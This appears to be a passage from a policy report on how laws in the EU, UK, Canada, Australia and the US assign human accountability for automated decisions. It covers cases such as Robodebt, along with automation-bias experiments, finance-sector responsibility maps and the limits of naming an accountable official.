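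These duties were due to start in August 2026. Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării și interzice aplicațiile* reports that a political agreement in May postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and border control, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. The duties were delayed so that technical standards would be ready first.

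The Act's definition of AI is a bigger limit for the cases in this report. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The program that added up the mother's wages by calendar month falls outside the Act now and would still do so in 2027, as would the software in most of the worst documented cases.

### The UK's looser rules

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation can now let software make a significant decision alone without meeting one of the three exceptions, unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them object, involve a human if they ask, and let them contest the result.

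This turns a duty to involve a human into a duty to offer a review. Its supporters can argue that most automated decisions are routine and that staff should spend their time on the contested ones. That depends on people complaining when a decision is wrong. A right to request a human is little help to people who don't know there is anything to object to, and some of HMRC's child benefit claimants may never have seen its letter.

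The Act lets ministers specify in regulations what counts as meaningful human involvement. Under the regulator's guidance on AI and data protection, a reviewer should be able to go against the system's recommendation, and should weigh it up with other relevant factors rather than apply it routinely. HMRC's child benefit suspensions in 2025, which came under the older rules, show how hard it would be to judge whether involvement is meaningful, because staff made every suspension but had little evidence except the travel match. If that counts as meaningful involvement, the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply, and the families have fewer rights than if software had acted alone, though they can still appeal under benefits law.

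### Rules that governments set for themselves

Canada has one of the more detailed schemes, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board sets for federal departments. It covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including simple rules. Departments answer a questionnaire about each system, which determines the system's impact level from I to IV. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where the effects are severe or hard to reverse.

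The directive also makes a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for compliance. It requires the department to tell people how to challenge a decision. A department that ignores the directive faces internal measures but no fine.

The scheme depends heavily on the impact level. Level II is for effects that are probably reversible and short-lived. A department could describe the effect on the mother's benefit that way because it can pay the arrears later, even though arrears paid in June would not help her buy food in April. A department that has an interest in avoiding the cost of human decisions may be too optimistic when it answers the questionnaire.

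Australia's AI policy for government, which took effect in September 2024, requires most federal agencies to name an official accountable for carrying it out. A second version, from December 2025, also requires an accountable owner for each AI use within its scope. An owner for each use is much closer to an accountability map than a single official for a whole agency is. But the policy applies only to AI, and the department that runs the aged care tool says its algorithm isn't AI.

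The Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended a broader, consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor it. The government accepted this in 2023 and opened a consultation on the framework in 2024. The promised law matters because Australia's current rules on automated decisions are scattered across individual Acts, some of which treat a computer's output as an official's decision without saying who must check it. From 10 December 2026, a separate change to the Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose the kinds of significant decisions in which computer programs play a major part. The change covers simple programs as well as AI, but it only requires disclosure in a privacy policy, which few people will read before a decision affects them.

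In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. When AI is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or access to services, the agency has to test it, train the people who operate it, ensure human oversight, and offer a timely human review and appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using any system that doesn't meet the requirements. A senior official can waive a requirement, and the memo does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. It binds only federal agencies, so it would not apply to a state unemployment system like Michigan's.

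### Insurers and employers in the United States

Some American laws are narrower but more specific about what the human has to do. Under Arizona's HB 2175, an insurer's medical director must individually review a claim or request for treatment before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. The director has to use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This covers a nurse's summary as well as an algorithm's score, which is sensible, since a doctor can accept either without checking it. California has required a qualified clinician to make such decisions since January 2025.

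If Cigna's doctors denied claims at one a second, they could hardly have met Arizona's standard. But state laws leave out many patients, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating employers' self-funded health plans, which cover many American workers, and overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage.

Since January 2024, federal Medicare Advantage rules have required insurers to base decisions about necessary care on the individual patient's circumstances, and to have a suitable health professional review any denial made on medical grounds. The government explained in February 2024 that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end the care based on the prediction alone. That description closely matches nH Predict. However, an insurer could satisfy the wording by having a doctor sign each denial, and the rules don't expressly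 forbid setting staff a target based on the predictions.

In September 2026 California banned employers from firing workers by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025. As with Article 22, the effect will depend on how courts interpret "alone". If a manager only confirms a list of names chosen by AI, a court will have to decide whether she made the decision to fire them. The ban may also not cover many of the people who most need it, because California treats app-based drivers as contractors. A 2020 ballot measure that Uber supported requires platforms to give drivers they remove an appeals process, but doesn't require a human to make the original decision.

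### Finance rules that name individuals

Financial regulators have gone furthest in requiring named people to be accountable. After the 2008 crisis, a UK parliamentary commission complained that top bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Under the resulting *Senior Managers Regime*, a regulator has to approve each senior manager before she takes up her post, and each has a *statement of responsibilities* setting out what she answers for.

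Banks, insurers and the largest of the other firms also keep a *responsibilities map*. It shows how the firm has divided responsibilities among its senior managers, who reports to whom, and how the arrangements fit together, so that a regulator can look for gaps. When a senior manager leaves, the firm has to take reasonable steps to give the successor the information needed to do the job. A benefits agency needs a similar handover when its head of child benefit changes.

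A regulator can penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a rule, she was responsible for the activity in which the breach happened, and she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take. The regulator has to prove all three. The original plan would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped that requirement before the regime began.

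The regime covers automated decisions, though it doesn't mention them. Suppose a bank's software closes the mother's account by mistake. The map should show which senior manager runs personal banking and which is responsible for technology. The regulator can question both and punish either manager for failing to take reasonable steps. Unlike an accountability map, this map doesn't list each kind of output. It is also a document for the firm and its regulators, so the mother won't find the name of anyone to call. Her remedy is to complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

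Australia's *Financial Accountability Regime* works in a similar way, under the regulators APRA and ASIC. Firms register their accountable executives, who must act with honesty, care and diligence and take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of financial law. Larger firms also submit an accountability statement for each executive and a map of how the roles connect. An executive must be responsible for handling disputes, and the map includes that person.

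The Australian rules link accountability to pay. A firm must hold back at least 40 per cent of an executive's larger bonuses for at least four years, and reduce them if she fails in her duties. An automated system may harm customers for years before anyone notices, and by then the firm would already have paid an ordinary bonus in full.

### How far these rules would reach the earlier cases

The table takes the rules that now exist, or will soon, in the place where each case happened.

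| Case | Closest rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | AI policy for government | None, because averaging isn't AI |
| MiDAS, Michigan | State law passed after the scandal | Stops fraud findings based solely on a computer's discrepancy, but not bad findings by staff |
| Aged care tool, Australia | AI policy for government | Little, because current law denies assessors an override |
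| Cigna's denials | State laws such as Arizona's and California's | Require a clinician's own judgement, except in many employers' plans |
| nH Predict | Federal Medicare Advantage rules | Forbid ending care on a prediction alone |
| Dutch childcare benefits | GDPR now, AI Act from December 2027 | Could expose a faulty risk model, but leaves the recovery rule in place |
| HMRC's travel data, UK | Data (Use and Access) Act | Applies only if staff had no meaningful involvement |

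Robodebt is the clearest gap, because Australia has no general equivalent of Article 22. A European government that raised debts the same way would probably break that article, since software alone turned an unanswered letter into a debt and no valid law authorised the method. Canada's directive would also have covered Robodebt, but its effect would have depended on how serious the department itself judged a wrongful debt to be.

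In the Dutch scandal, the recovery rule caused most of the harm, so a law about automated decisions would have addressed only part of it. Horizon is even further outside the scope of these laws, because people at the Post Office chose to prosecute. The sub-postmasters needed access to the error logs and a fairer rule of evidence more than they needed a human in the process.

The EU's Digital Services Act partly protects people whose online accounts are closed. It requires online platforms to give reasons when they suspend a user and to handle complaints under the supervision of qualified staff rather than rely on automation alone. Instagram users in the EU have a right to the kind of review that others got only after the BBC called Meta. But the complaints rule covers services that spread content to the public, so it might not help someone like the father in San Francisco, who lost private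 email and stored photographs.

Software also has to implement the legal duty. Australia's Parliament gave officials a choice about whether to cancel unemployment benefits, but the software did not provide for that choice. A regulator that checks only whether an organisation has a policy on human review would miss this kind of failure.

The duty to name someone is strongest in finance and weakest for the public bodies behind many of these cases. Canada's directive and Australia's AI policy name officials, but neither penalises them personally as the finance rules do. If a British bank wrongly closes the mother's account, a regulator can ask a named executive what they did to prevent it, and can ban them from the industry if they did too little. None of these laws requires the benefits agency that pays into her account to name anyone if it wrongly stops her payments.

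## Whether naming an accountable person prevents harm

A law could require the benefits agency to name its head of child benefit as accountable for every stopped payment. The argument for such a law is that she would take more care because she would have to explain any wrong result. She would have the calendar-month rule tested before anyone used it, give her caseworkers time to open the wage records, and ask questions when calls to the helpline increased. Fewer families would then lose their money, and those who did would get it back sooner.

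To test this, the agency would have to count the payments it wrongly stopped and the days it took to restore them, both before and after it named someone, and compare the results with those of offices that named no one. No one appears to have published such a study of any organisation.

Testing whether naming an accountable person prevents harm would not be especially hard. The agency could name accountable people in half of its offices, chosen at random, and ask outside reviewers to check a random sample of decisions from each half. Complaints would be a poor measure because having a named person makes it easier to complain, so the count might rise even as decisions improved. If 4 per cent of decisions are wrong without an accountable person and 3 per cent are wrong with one, the reviewers would need about 5,300 decisions from each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.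 At 700 results a day, the agency produces enough decisions for both samples in about three weeks. The reviewers would need more decisions if errors cluster in particular offices.

### Experiments with students and pilots

The closest evidence comes from psychologists who studied automation bias in simulated aircraft. Skitka first measured the size of this bias in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students tracked a target, watched gauges and followed a map, and half of them had a computer aid that prompted them when to act. The aid missed 6 of 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another 6. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always accurate.

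Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it did not flag, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions. They still got more events right overall than students without it (88.67 against 83.68), because the aid was usually correct.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a similar task to test whether accountability would help. Students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions afterwards made fewer errors of both kinds. Having to justify their speed or how well they tracked the target did not have the same effect. A benefits agency should therefore be careful about what it asks caseworkers to justify, since making them answer for the number of claims they clear holds them accountable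 for speed.

The result did not clearly hold for professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, gave airline pilots simulated flights with similar failures, and making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only when they analysed the data afterwards. This may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. The experimenters may also have added little to the accountability that pilots already feel for their passengers.

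In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins found "surprisingly little research" on the subject and cited one later experiment, from 2017, in which accountability again improved performance. In another experiment, people chose job applicants with the help of an AI system's recommendations. Those who learned about the system's possible errors checked its output more thoroughly, but those who were reminded of their responsibility did not.

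A wider review by the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock in 1999 helps explain the mixed results. They concluded that accountability makes people think harder only under fairly narrow conditions. Before she decides, the person has to know that someone will question her, and she must not know what answer the questioner wants. The questioner should be well informed and interested in how she reached the decision. For example, a caseworker who knows that her manager wants claims closed can satisfy him without opening the wage records.

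These experiments also tested the person at the screen. An accountability map usually names someone more senior, who never sees the mother's claim and can prevent the error only by changing the rule, the staffing or the software. The experiments don't address whether naming that senior person leads them to make such changes.

### What ten years of named bankers show

The UK's Senior Managers Regime maps responsibilities to named senior people, and regulators have evaluated it. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, reported in December 2020 that about 95 per cent of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But firms have an obvious reason to give their own supervisor a positive answer, and there was no comparison group of firms outside the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority's 2019 review of banks, which relied heavily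 on interviews, was less favourable because many firms could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

Neither evaluation measured whether customers suffered fewer wrong decisions. The regulators' evidence shows that firms changed their paperwork and that managers talk about their duties. Managers may well behave better too, but the evidence can't show how much better.

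In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not access their money. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the supplier was ready. The regime therefore penalised someone who could have insisted on better evidence before the move, rather than branch staff. But having a named senior manager had not prevented the failure, and his fine came five years after it.

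### Whether organisations fill in the record

A map also depends on organisations completing it honestly, and experience with other disclosure duties is discouraging. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit and to notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices.

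The other employers, for which no audit was found, had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law. An agency that could decide for itself which outputs need an accountable person could avoid naming one in the same way.

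Enforcement was weak too. The state comptroller's auditors reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

The UK's register of government algorithms is closer to an accountability map, because its template includes the role of the senior official responsible for each tool. Central departments have had to use the register since February 2024, but it contained only 33 records by January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. Publication has become more common since the duty began, but the register can't help people affected by a tool it doesn't list.

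### What happened to individuals after Robodebt

Robodebt had no accountability map, so investigators had to work out afterwards who should answer for what. They spent several years doing this thoroughly, but the consequences for individuals were small.

The Royal Commission put its referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter in July 2023. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary*, the Royal Commission referred people for a conduct inquiry only if they could face a sanction, which meant current staff. Ministers and department heads added others, for a total of 16. Some of the former department heads argued that nobody had the power to investigate them, and Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to settle the question.

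The Australian Public Service Commission announced the results the next month. Twelve people had breached the code of conduct 97 times. Two of them were former heads of the department that ran Robodebt, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it over Robodebt. According to the IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*, it thought the Royal Commission had already explored their conduct and that it would find little new evidence. Mondaq's *The NACC confirms investigation of 6 referrals from the Robodebt Scheme* reports that an inspector then criticised the commission's head for not stepping aside despite a conflict of interest, and a former High Court judge reversed the decision not to investigate. The investigation began in April 2025, and more than 40 witnesses gave evidence.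 The commission reported the findings in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026).

| People | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and Leon | 25 breaches of the code | Public naming; no sanction possible, because they had left |
| Ten other current and former officials | 72 breaches of the code | Reprimands, fines and demotions recommended for the four still employed, one of whom retired first |
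| Mark Withnell | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled another department about the Cabinet proposal in 2015 | Public finding; no referral to prosecutors |
| Serena Wilson | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Public finding; no referral to prosecutors |
| The other four people referred, including Campbell and Scott Morrison | No corrupt conduct | None from this investigation |

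Information Age's *Failure of government* quotes Leon as saying the government ended her job because it "did not welcome frank and fearless advice". The Australian Public Service Commission had found that she was too slow to tell her minister about the advice that Robodebt was unlawful, and too slow to stop averaging.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that Withnell and Wilson were not prosecuted because key admissions made during the investigation can't be used in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was not enough. This matters for anyone designing an accountability rule. Accountability to a forum, as Bovens describes it, involves both an explanation and the possibility of consequences, but here the powers used to obtain the explanation did not help secure a conviction.

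The Australian Public Service Commission withheld the names of the other ten officials. It argued that people who had left could lose their current jobs if they were named, for conduct that would not have got them dismissed, and that fear of being named would make officials less cooperative in several hundred other inquiries each year. These concerns are reasonable when the purpose of naming someone is punishment, but weaker when it is to explain a decision. An accountability map would also have named the post-holders long before anyone knew something had gone wrong.

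The people who had paid false debts received money from the government, not from any of the officials. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) approved A$475 million in further compensation on 23 June 2026. He put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The settlement covers people who became psychiatrically ill after the death of someone with a Robodebt. It also covers a new claim that officials had misused their public office. The settlement ended the case, so that claim never went to trial.

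Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 claimants have registered. They will receive about A$3,500 each on average, after A$35 million goes to the company that funded the lawsuit. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, these payments are on top of refunds and about A$112 million distributed in 2022. Fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

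### Whether the findings changed later systems

The head of the Australian Public Service Commission said in 2024 that the Royal Commission, and the knowledge that officials are held accountable, had "shifted behaviour in the public sector". He offered no measurements, and two later cases suggest that the claim was optimistic.

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023, after months of televised hearings in which senior officials had to explain why they had not acted on legal doubts. Two months later, outside lawyers warned the employment department that its automated benefit cancellations might be unlawful, and the department took almost ten months to pause them. The aged care tool went live without an override in November 2025, more than a year after Campbell and Leon were publicly named. Neither case proves that naming had no effect, since nobody can count the bad systems that officials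 decided not to build because they were worried. But the first case is evidence against the idea that fear of a public inquiry makes departments act quickly.

The two main assessments of the Robodebt reforms seem to disagree. The National Anti-Corruption Commission made no recommendations in 2026, because it thought changes to the budget process and to how agencies deal with the Ombudsman should prevent this kind of corrupt conduct from recurring. Carney (2026) argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms leave the larger danger mostly unaddressed.

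The anti-corruption body and Carney, a law professor, are answering different questions. The anti-corruption body asked whether an official could mislead Cabinet or the Ombudsman again. Carney asks what would happen to a new automated scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, which could be created without anyone lying. He also imagines a scheme that uses machine learning. For each scheme, he asks whether people would know that software was involved, whether they could get the decision about them reviewed, and whether a successful review would lead anyone to correct the same error for everyone else.

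Carney concludes that the reforms have restored adequate ways to correct an individual's decision but neglect harm to people who never ask for a correction. The workings of a future scheme could also still be kept secret. His test is a good one because a court ruling on legality finally ended Robodebt, after tribunals, the Ombudsman and parliamentary committees had all failed to, and such a ruling could not stop a lawful scheme that produced equally bad debts. His argument is a thought experiment, so it identifies gaps in the reforms but does not show how often they will harm people.

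### When the nearest person takes the blame

Naming the wrong person can also do harm. In what Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, the human closest to a failure takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed it.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel had gone out. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Thinking there was too much water, they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted. Early accounts blamed the operators. A presidential commission agreed that they had made serious mistakes, but also criticised their training, the control room and the companies' failure to learn from earlier incidents.

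If an agency responds to a wrongly stopped payment by naming the overloaded caseworker as the accountable person, it blames her without changing the screen that showed her green ticks.

One reply is that the map should name whoever could have changed the system. In the case of Three Mile Island, such people existed. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and the operators had made a similar mistake. Engineers at the company that built both reactors had urged it to send other plants clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident. A map that made one of the company's managers answerable for those instructions would have named someone with the power to issue them.

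I find no case in which this reply is wrong in principle, but it can fail in practice.

A senior person may not know what their staff know. Scott Morrison had the power to stop Robodebt in 2015. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* reports that the sealed chapter referred him for allegedly allowing Cabinet to be misled, but the anti-corruption investigation cleared him. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the investigation blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading.

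A rule can partly address this by making the named person responsible for asking. The Senior Managers Regime does so through its duty to take reasonable steps, and the Australian Public Service Commission told officials that "but I wasn't told" is not a sufficient excuse. Neither helps much when the named person asks the right question and a subordinate lies.

Naming an accountable person also fails to prevent harm if the agency doesn't give that person the budget to act. For example, a head of child benefit might be able to hold back a batch of decisions but not hire a second reviewer, because ministers have already budgeted for the savings. She is then in much the same position as her caseworker.

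### Naming compared with the alternatives

Making the organisation pay is the best established alternative, and it works even when nobody can identify the person at fault. But it deters less than it could because most people never claim. If an agency wrongly withholds £1,000 from each of 1,000 people and 12 per cent challenge it successfully, it repays £120,000 and keeps £880,000. The economists Polinsky and Shavell showed in 1998 that damages should equal the harm divided by the chance of having to pay, which here means about £8,300 for each successful claimant. A class action can have a similar effect by including people who would not have sued alone.

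That calculation assumes that the organisation minds losing money, as a company usually does. When a government pays, the money comes from taxpayers, and the officials who promised the savings may have moved on. Individual accountability can therefore add more in a benefits agency than in a company facing large damages.

Independent audits find errors that nobody has complained about, which compensation claims and a name on a letter don't do reliably. The New York comptroller found 17 possible cases where the city had found one, so the result can depend heavily on who does the checking. But an auditor usually can't restart a payment or rewrite a rule, so somebody inside the agency still has to act on the report.

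Making one person accountable for a whole batch of decisions is one way of naming an individual. Its effect on harm is untested, like that of the other maps, but the sampling that goes with it would provide the data for a test.

Leaving the decision to people is the most direct way to prevent an automated system's errors, and also the most expensive. Michigan reversed a smaller share of its investigators' fraud findings than of its computer's, but it still had to reverse many of the investigators' findings.

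An agency can often keep the software and return one step of the process to a person, as HM Revenue & Customs did when it restored its check of employment records. An accountable person might have insisted on keeping that check from the start. But the check would have protected families no matter who ordered it, so an agency that can't afford both the check and an accountable person should pay for the check.
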